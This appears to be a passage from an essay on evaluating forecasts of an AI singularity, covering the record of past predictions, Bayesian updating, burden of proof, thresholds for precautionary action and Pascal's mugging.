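Either side can pick famous examples that suit it, so it helps to look at larger samples. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and in each group about a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting the date, and that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

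Part of that conclusion was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the "expert" column in the spreadsheet actually recorded how people had reached their predictions, for instance by relying on expert authority instead of a model. Kurzweil, Good and several others were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept this, and Armstrong produced new figures:

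| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the samples are small. Researchers working on general AI are the most optimistic. They may know more than the others, but people who expect success soon are also more likely to choose that field, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the table.

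The same study tested the Maes–Garreau law. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that colleagues who predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers tended to put the date around their own seventieth birthdays, when they could still benefit. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That refutes the claim that people choose dates near the very end of their lives. It doesn't rule out the milder claim that people prefer a date they will live to see, which would need a different test.

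The evidence that AI forecasters have always been too optimistic is weaker than common summaries of this history suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which Muehlhauser describes, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* finds that forecasts have looked fairly similar over time, apart from a few optimistic ones at the very beginning.

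Forecasts about other technologies have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked a panel to judge the list after the deadline, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had happened, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

Results like these depend heavily on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged a sample of the same predictions and found about as many wrong as right. They rated more than half of his predictions for 2019 as false. Getting about half right at ten years is quite good, and the drop at twenty is what we would expect if errors build up along a chain. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong,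 Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil and Dreyfus among its five case studies.

Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster of human-level AI gets only one case and may wait decades for the answer, which is another reason to expect poor forecasts. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores comes much closer to meeting these conditions, so someone with a strong record of doing so deserves some trust, but mainly about benchmark scores.

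### Why the record is hard to read

The answer depends on which past predictions one counts as similar. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, and all those whose dates have passed were wrong. A critic could put the singularity in this class and so give it a probability near zero. But this class could never contain a success, because nobody would be left to record it. An advocate could instead choose Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computing and start from a probability of 80%. Neither choice is obviously right, so it is best to try several classes and see how much the answer changes.

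Vague wording makes failures hard to identify. Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", and people could argue for decades about whether that prediction failed. Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test has a similar problem. In 2025 researchers reported that a language model had passed a five-minute version, but Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour conversations.

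People also remember bold failures better than modest successes. In the most striking quotation from the early years, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The quotation, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, may not be accurate, since Minsky denied having said it and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Far fewer people quote the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that people would work in partnership with computers for a period that might last 10 years or 500 before machines could do much thinking alone. Judging by its name, the archive Boys Who Cried AI is also probably weighted toward forecasts that failed.

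The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the forecasts in a closely related collection come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If the members of a group got their dates from each other, ten failed forecasts from that group may be little more informative than one.

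The most serious problem with judging by past predictions is that every deadline set before a one-time event fails, however close it is. By the end of 1996, every prediction that a computer would be chess champion by then had failed, yet Deep Blue won five months later. If human-level AI ever arrives, every earlier deadline for it will have failed too. An advocate should worry more about a predicted date that moves a year later with each year that passes, as Good's did. The AI Futures Project's dates have been unstable, but they have moved both earlier and later, so they don't fit that pattern.

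### How far to lower a credence

A poor record of past predictions is mainly evidence about the kind of argument behind them, so it should lower trust in a new argument of that kind. The formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments then gives the updated confidence in the conclusion.

Suppose Ines reads an argument for a singularity by 2045. If arguments of this kind are informative, she would give the singularity a probability of 0.7. If they are worthless, she would fall back on 0.1, which reflects everything else she knows. Before looking at the record she thinks each is equally likely, so her credence is

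0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Now she looks at past predictions that rested on similar arguments. She assumes that each had a 50% chance of failing if such arguments are informative and a 95% chance if they are worthless. All 15 of the ones that have come due failed, but they came from people who influenced each other, so she treats them as three independent failures. The probability that such arguments are informative becomes

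0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) = 0.13

and her credence in the singularity drops to

0.13 × 0.7 + 0.87 × 0.1 = 0.18

The record has cut her credence by more than half. If she had treated all 15 failures as independent, it would have dropped to 0.10. No number of failures could lower it further, and for that she would need evidence against the singularity itself.

New evidence can also raise a low estimate. Suppose she then sees a measurement that is five times as likely if a singularity is coming by 2045 as if it isn't. Her 0.18 rises to 0.52, and her 0.10 rises to 0.36. The estimates still differ by 16 percentage points depending on whether she treats the old failures as independent, so she should give both.

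As with any use of this formula, she shouldn't also lower the steps of the argument because of the same failures.

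## Deciding who must prove what, and how much proof is enough

Ines now has a range of credences, but she can still get stuck between an advocate who says nobody has shown a singularity to be impossible and a sceptic who says nobody has shown one to be coming. Each wants the other to supply the proof. The burden of proof determines who must provide evidence and what to conclude if they don't. Lawyers have the longest experience of assigning it.

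### Two duties in court

Macagno and Walton (2010), in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, distinguish two duties that lawyers call the "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. If a party offers none, the judge can decide the issue without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury by the end of the trial. It stays with the same party throughout, while the burden of production can pass back and forth between the parties.

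The burden of persuasion also comes with a standard of proof. In most civil cases, the party with the burden only needs more convincing evidence than the other side. Some civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Telling someone "the burden is on you" is therefore incomplete without stating the claim they must prove and the standard they must meet.

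The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore gave an example from outside the courtroom. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M to keep the money. M will invest only after learning that the property is profitable. If M remains in doubt, A loses, even if B says nothing. B still takes a chance by keeping quiet, because even a very weak argument from A might persuade M. Wigmore called A's burden the risk of nonpersuasion.

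An advocate of the singularity is in A's position whenever the audience's default is to carry on as before. In 1965 Good offered an argument but hardly any evidence, so a strict judge might have stopped the case before it reached a jury. METR's measurements at Anthropic now meet the burden of production, so the case would reach the jury. Whether they also meet the burden of persuasion depends on the standard of proof, which the two sides have seldom agreed on.

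### Burdens in ordinary argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton has done much to bring the idea of burden of proof into everyday argument. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) defined it as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. This allocation depends partly on the claims at issue, the rules of the discussion, the initial plausibility of each claim, and special considerations such as safety.

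Walton used this to explain why some arguments from ignorance are reasonable. An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it true, or as true because nobody has proved it false. Suppose a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books don't mention the dress. A judge can reasonably rule against her because it was up to her to prove that she handed it over. She can't win by pointing out that the cleaner hasn't proved she didn't hand it over.

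Legal standards of proof may not suit a debate about the future. In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford complained of a "hasty transference" from law, as Macagno and Walton report. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a level of proof at which to convict. Two people discussing the singularity may only want to know how far to raise or lower their credence, which doesn't require such a level. Macagno and Walton reply that everyday arguments also have an issue to settle, even if unstated, and that without one we couldn't tell whether a remark was relevant. That seems right, but it shows only that a discussion needs a topic, not that it needs a set level of proof.

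Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, proposed judging arguments by probability instead. On their account, an argument's strength depends on how probable its conclusion was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. An argument from ignorance is then strong if somebody has searched in a way that would probably have found something if it were there. For example, "This drug is safe, because careful trials found no toxic effects" can be strong. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak because ghosts were improbable to begin with and nobody has a good test for them.

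The same calculation works for the sceptic who says that nobody has found an AI feedback loop. Let T be the claim that a strong loop is operating at some laboratory. Then

P(T/no sign) = P(no sign/T) × P(T) / P(no sign)

Suppose the probability of T starts at 0.3, and a search has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the search would detect a real loop 90% of the time and finds nothing, the probability of T falls to 0.04. If it would detect one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.27. Outsiders who look for a loop in public benchmark scores are probably closer to the second case.

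Walton and the probabilists disagree more sharply about chains. Walton held that people should commit to a plan only as far as its weakest link allows. But the weakest link sets only an upper limit on the chain's probability. The earlier chain of six steps, each with a probability of 0.9, had a probability of only about 0.53, so an advocate who has defended every step to a high standard may still not have defended the conclusion to that standard.

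### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the advocates. They predict that rapid growth will continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, which Thorstad considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that no evidence rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Advocates need to give "many excellent reasons", and Thorstad thinks a low credence is appropriate until they do.

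A footnote defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which therefore needs strong evidence to become credible. The principle then follows from the rules of probability, and the only dispute is about the numbers.

Suppose the prior odds on a singularity by some date are 1 to 1,000. A finding doubles the odds if it is twice as likely when a singularity is coming as when it isn't. Ten independent findings of this kind multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds are now 1,024 to 1,000, a probability of just over one half. To reach 95%, the advocate would need between four and five more doublings. Here is how the result depends on the starting point:

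| Prior odds | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 76% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 3% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 51% |

So several modest findings can make an extraordinary claim credible, as long as they are independent. If the ten findings turn out to be five measurements, each reported by two groups, the odds double only five times, and the probability is 3% instead of 51%. Much of the evidence about AI comes from a few companies and a few benchmarks, so this correction could be large.

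An ordinary report can also count as "extraordinary evidence." Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 482,193 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The prior probability was one in a million, yet readers rightly believe the report. Even if the paper misprints one result in a thousand, only about one misprint in a million would show that particular number, so the report is about a billion times as likely if the ticket won as if it lost.

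Spectacular evidence can equally be weak. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example, because a narrow acceleration could have produced it too.

### Where the prior comes from

In the table above, the choice of prior matters more than several of the findings put together. Thorstad doesn't give a number. One could try to calculate one with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* years, the rule gives it this chance of happening at least once in the next *m*:

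*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Artificial intelligence has been a field of research for about 70 years without producing a singularity. If we count from the start of the field, the rule gives a probability of 24/95, or 25%, for a singularity in the 24 years to 2050. If we count from the first humans, roughly 300,000 years ago, it gives 0.008%. The two priors differ by a factor of about 3,000 only because they use different starting dates.

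The longer period is clearly misleading because it includes the Stone Age, when nobody could have built a superintelligence. The shorter one is too generous, because computers in 1960 hardly offered a real opportunity either. The rule also starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which raises its estimates for events nobody has ever seen. It is easy to defend a prior somewhere between these extremes, but not a very exact one.

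Ines can avoid part of the problem by giving priors to the steps instead of the conclusion. The claim that AI will surpass people at research has some precedent, because AI has surpassed people at many other tasks. Precedent is less favorable to the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many doublings, since the growth of world population and of much else has levelled off. The word "extraordinary" fits this second claim much better.

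Here too she shouldn't count the same doubt twice. If she sets a low prior because growth usually slows down, she shouldn't lower her credence again when she reads Thorstad's examples of slowing growth.

### Does "no singularity" need evidence too?

The philosopher William Lycan argued that anyone who calls something impossible owes an argument, while those who think it possible can assume so by default. An advocate of the singularity might adopt this rule, while a sceptic might prefer the rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013) offer a way to sort out such disputes by distinguishing the duty to *have* enough evidence for a view from the duty to *present* that evidence to others.

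When the only aim is to find the truth, both sides equally need evidence. Any evidence that raises the probability of a singularity lowers the probability of "no singularity" by the same amount, so neither claim can be held to a stricter test than the other. Someone who is 99.9% sure that there will be no singularity this century needs grounds for being that sure. Even someone who insists that nobody should have a view needs grounds for that.

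The duty to present evidence exists to make discussion efficient, so it can fall much more heavily on one side. Nobody asks for a source when someone says that dinosaurs are extinct, but anyone who denies it should expect questions. For most of the time since 1965, advocates of a singularity have been denying what everyone took for granted, so it made sense for them to present evidence first. Once they have presented measurements, the duty passes to sceptics to say what is wrong with the measurements.

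The sceptics' one real advantage is that their claim is much less specific. "No singularity by 2050" is true if AI stalls, if governments stop it, or if it improves steadily for a century. That is a good reason to give the denial a higher starting probability, but that reason is itself evidence, and the sceptic should be able to state it.

People also move from withholding belief to disbelief. Walton describes an argument from ignorance as this move, from having no commitment to a claim to being committed to its opposite. If advocates of the singularity haven't convinced someone, it doesn't follow that there won't be one, unless a convincing argument would probably have turned up by now if the claim were true.

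A Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, dealt with unequal starting points by having the audience vote before and after each debate. The side that gained more support won, even if the other side still had more at the end. By that rule, an advocate who raises a listener's estimate of the probability of a singularity from 0.1% to 5% has argued very well, although the listener still thinks it unlikely. The rule is useful for judging debaters, but it is a bad way to decide whether to believe in a singularity.

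### Hattiangadi and Häggström

In November 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed about whether the idea of a technological singularity deserves any credence. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi had argued in a video clip that claims that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 are "completely baseless". Such claims rely on machines that build machines smarter than us. Hattiangadi objected that nobody can say what operations this would require, because nobody knows how to build such a machine, and if people knew, they would have done it already. Hattiangadi therefore called the premise "purely speculative" and concluded that there is no rational basis for concern.

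Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replied that this argument proves too much. It uses no fact about AI except that it doesn't exist yet. If the argument worked, it would rule out concern about every future technology, since people never know the details of something they haven't invented. Economists' growth forecasts would have no rational basis either, because they depend mainly on new and improved technology. It would also follow that Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was justified and that Einstein and Szilard had no justification for their August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

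The letter is the better of these examples because in 1939 nobody knew how to build the bomb, yet taking the warning seriously was plainly reasonable. A defender of Hattiangadi could say that growth forecasts extend a long measured trend and don't rely on any particular invention, but that reply doesn't work for the bomb.

Hattiangadi's argument has another weakness, specific to AI. Its central premise assumes that builders have to know which operations their machine will carry out. Like Dreyfus's argument about rules, this doesn't fit machine learning, where training produces operations that engineers often can't describe even afterwards.

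Hattiangadi's argument would be harder to answer if it were narrower. Anyone who says that superhuman AI is *likely* by a particular year should explain how it will come about, and a gap in that explanation is a good reason to doubt the date. But Hattiangadi goes from "they haven't shown that it is likely" to "there is no reason for concern", which doesn't follow, because a person can be concerned about something unlikely.

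Häggström's reply is also limited, because it defeats a blanket dismissal without making any particular technology more probable. Szilard was right about the chain reaction and Drexler was wrong that we would have molecular assemblers by 2015, though nobody knew how to build either one at the time. Häggström therefore refers readers to detailed studies of the feedback loop, including Eth and Davidson's, which contain some speculation but also data.

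### Direction, speed and scale

Later that month, the philosopher Dan Williams set out a more moderate scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building AI, systems far beyond the best humans will quickly follow, and these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Each prediction combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale.

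Williams leans towards doubting the speed and scale of the predicted change. Like Thorstad, he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he thinks responsible sceptics must admit how fast AI is improving and not assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. He also thinks that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive. The best ones are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, patchier superintelligence and more gradual social change, but not to doubt where things are heading. Sceptics must therefore allow that the other side might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

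This puts some of the burden of proof back on the sceptics, though less than it may seem. Chalmers said in 2010 that he had no knockdown arguments *for* a singularity. If neither side can settle the question, both need to give probabilities, because "they might be right" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

Being right about the direction of change also counts for less here than in most disputes, because a singularity is by definition a matter of speed and scale. A feedback loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself would double the pace of progress, so advocates would be right about the direction, but there would be no singularity. Advocates therefore can't meet the burden of proof for a singularity by showing only that progress will speed up.

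### How sure one has to be before acting

A person can reasonably act on a claim without believing it. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a man who has come to clean his sibling's gutters and finds that his own ladder is too short. Should he climb the sibling's ladder instead? Say that clean gutters are worth 1 unit to him and a bad fall would cost 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the ladder is safe, he should climb only if

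*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000

which means that *p* must be above 99.9%. If he is 99% sure that the ladder is safe, he believes it is safe and should still stay on the ground. The burden of proof is uneven here, although the evidence treats both possibilities alike, because one kind of mistake costs so much more than the other. If he were choosing between two roads to an appointment and either mistake would make him equally late, the burden would be even again.

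Chalmers applies this kind of reasoning to the singularity. He holds that "even a small chance" of one is reason enough to think about what forms it might take and whether people can influence it, because it could cure all known diseases or end the human race.

How small a chance? Let *p* be the probability of a disaster if nobody prepares, *L* the loss it would cause, *f* the fraction of the risk that an action removes, and *C* the cost of the action. Without the action, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *f*)*L*, plus the cost *C*. Acting is better if

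*p* × *fL* > *C*

The avoidable loss is *fL*, so the rule is to act when the probability times *fL* exceeds the cost, *C*. The probability must therefore exceed *C*/(*fL*) to justify the action.

Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. With invented figures for three possible actions, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Avoidable loss | Act if *p* is above |
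|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the problem | $10 million | 0.1% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Monitor AI laboratories | $1 billion | 1% | $100 billion | 1% |
| Halt development for years | $1 trillion | 50% | $5 trillion | 20% |

Ines used the record of past predictions to estimate an 18% probability of a singularity by 2045. If she thinks one in three such events would end in disaster without preparation, *p* is 6%. She should then support the study and the monitoring and oppose the halt, even though she believes there will probably be no singularity by 2045. Chalmers asked only for thought, the least demanding of the three actions, so his "small chance" can be small, but anyone who uses the same words to defend a halt needs a much larger chance.

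The downside has to include whatever people give up. A halt would delay any cures that AI might bring. Thorstad observes that the singularity hypothesis has helped move charitable money away from global health and development and towards preventing catastrophes from AI. The downside of that change is losing the good the money would have done where it was.

Waiting for better evidence is another option, and often the best one. It works when the warning comes before the damage, or when people can learn from the damage and try again. Häggström grants that trial and error has served humanity well, because after a fatal plane crash other inventors could improve the design. But he argues that a badly designed superintelligence might leave nobody to improve it. If he is right, anyone who argues for waiting should weigh that risk.

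The rule also explains which chained warnings deserve attention. Hahn and Oaksford judge slippery-slope arguments, in which one step supposedly leads to a distant bad result, by both how likely the result is and how bad it would be. A warning that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use is stronger than a warning that it will increase listening to reggae, even if both results are equally likely, because only the increase in heroin use is bad. A warning that banning private automatic weapons will lead to communism is weak, however bad communism would be, because the chain is so improbable.

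### Pascal's mugging

That last example raises a problem, because a bad enough outcome seems to make up for any improbability. Suppose a stranger asks Ines for her wallet, which contains $10. He has no weapon, but he promises to return tomorrow and use magic powers to give her something worth $100 trillion. She gives this one chance in a trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of $100, so under the rule she should hand over the wallet. He can offset any lower probability she assigns by promising more. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

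Critics say that warnings about AI work the same way. The advocate multiplies a small probability by the value of everyone who might ever live, and the product outweighs every ordinary concern.

The usual reply is that the probability is too large for this to count as a mugging. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have far less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Ines's 6% is more like the risk of a fire than the chance that the stranger can do magic.

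This is a good reply on behalf of a government, but it may not help a single donor, because the tiny number can be *f* instead of *p*. Say that a gift of $100 would remove one part in a trillion of the risk. With *p* at 6% and a loss of $10 trillion, it prevents an expected loss of 60 cents, so the donor should spend the money on something else. If the donor counts future generations and makes the loss a million times larger, the same gift prevents an expected loss of $600,000. Nothing has changed except the size of the stakes, and nobody has evidence that the gift removes one part in a trillion of the risk and doesn't slightly increase it. (Small contributions can be worthwhile when they add up, as votes do, but then there should be evidence that the whole effort works.)

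Other replies change the rule itself:

- *Ignore very small probabilities.* This gets rid of the stranger, but it depends on how one divides up the future. A 1% risk consists of 10,000 scenarios with a chance of one in a million each, and someone who ignored every one of them would ignore the whole risk. The cut-off has to apply to the total.
- *Lower the probability as the promise grows.* The more the stranger offers, the less likely he is to have it. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, he gains nothing by exaggerating. It is harder to say why it should always fall that fast.
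- *Put a ceiling on value.* No promise can then be large enough. But close to the ceiling, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing.
- *Look for opposite possibilities.* Perhaps the stranger is testing people and will punish those who pay. With no evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out. This works less well for AI, where there is some evidence about which precautions help.

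Each of these has difficulties, but Ines doesn't have to choose one to protect herself. She can cap the loss she assumes at a size people already plan for and see whether the action still passes. The monitoring still passes, because with a loss of $10 trillion the threshold is 1%, and her 6% is well above it. She should give much less weight to an argument that passes only with astronomical stakes.

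### Forecasters and developers

A forecaster and a developer could agree on every fact and both estimate a 10% chance that an AI system will escape human control. The forecaster only needs the estimate to fit the evidence. The developer, who wants to release the system, has to show that the risk is low enough to accept, and a 10% estimate doesn't show that.

The developer's burden is heavier because, as with the man and his ladder, a wrong "safe" verdict would hurt someone. Here it would hurt other people, who haven't agreed to take the risk. Developers also hold most of the evidence, so they can produce it far more easily than anyone else. "Nobody has proved that our system is dangerous" is therefore a bad argument from a developer, much as it was a bad argument for the customer to say that the cleaner couldn't prove the dress never arrived. In one version of the ladder story by Aijaz and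 colleagues, an insurer forbids the man to climb any ladder that hasn't passed a particular safety test, even if he reasonably believes it is safe.

The private version of Anthropic's 2026 risk report estimated that AI had sped up research by a little under a factor of 2, and possibly more. That is a reasonable forecast. But if the company had a duty to show that the speed-up had not reached 2, this estimate would fall far short, because it leaves a serious chance that the true figure was above 2.

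The case also shows why having evidence and presenting it are separate duties. Anthropic may have had good grounds for telling the public that the factor was not yet 2, but readers who saw only that statement couldn't check those grounds. An outside reviewer with access to the private version can partly make up for this, if the public has reason to trust the reviewer.

The standard of proof for AI developers can be too strict as well as too lax. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow asks how strong evidence should be before a court holds someone liable, if the aim is to maximize social welfare. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones, and he finds that the best standard depends on almost none of the considerations behind traditional legal standards. A similar trade-off applies to AI. If regulators demanded certainty, developers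 couldn't release anything, including systems that would prevent more harm than they cause. A sensible standard would rise with the damage a system could do, so a program that recommends films would need much less proof of safety than one that designs its own successor.
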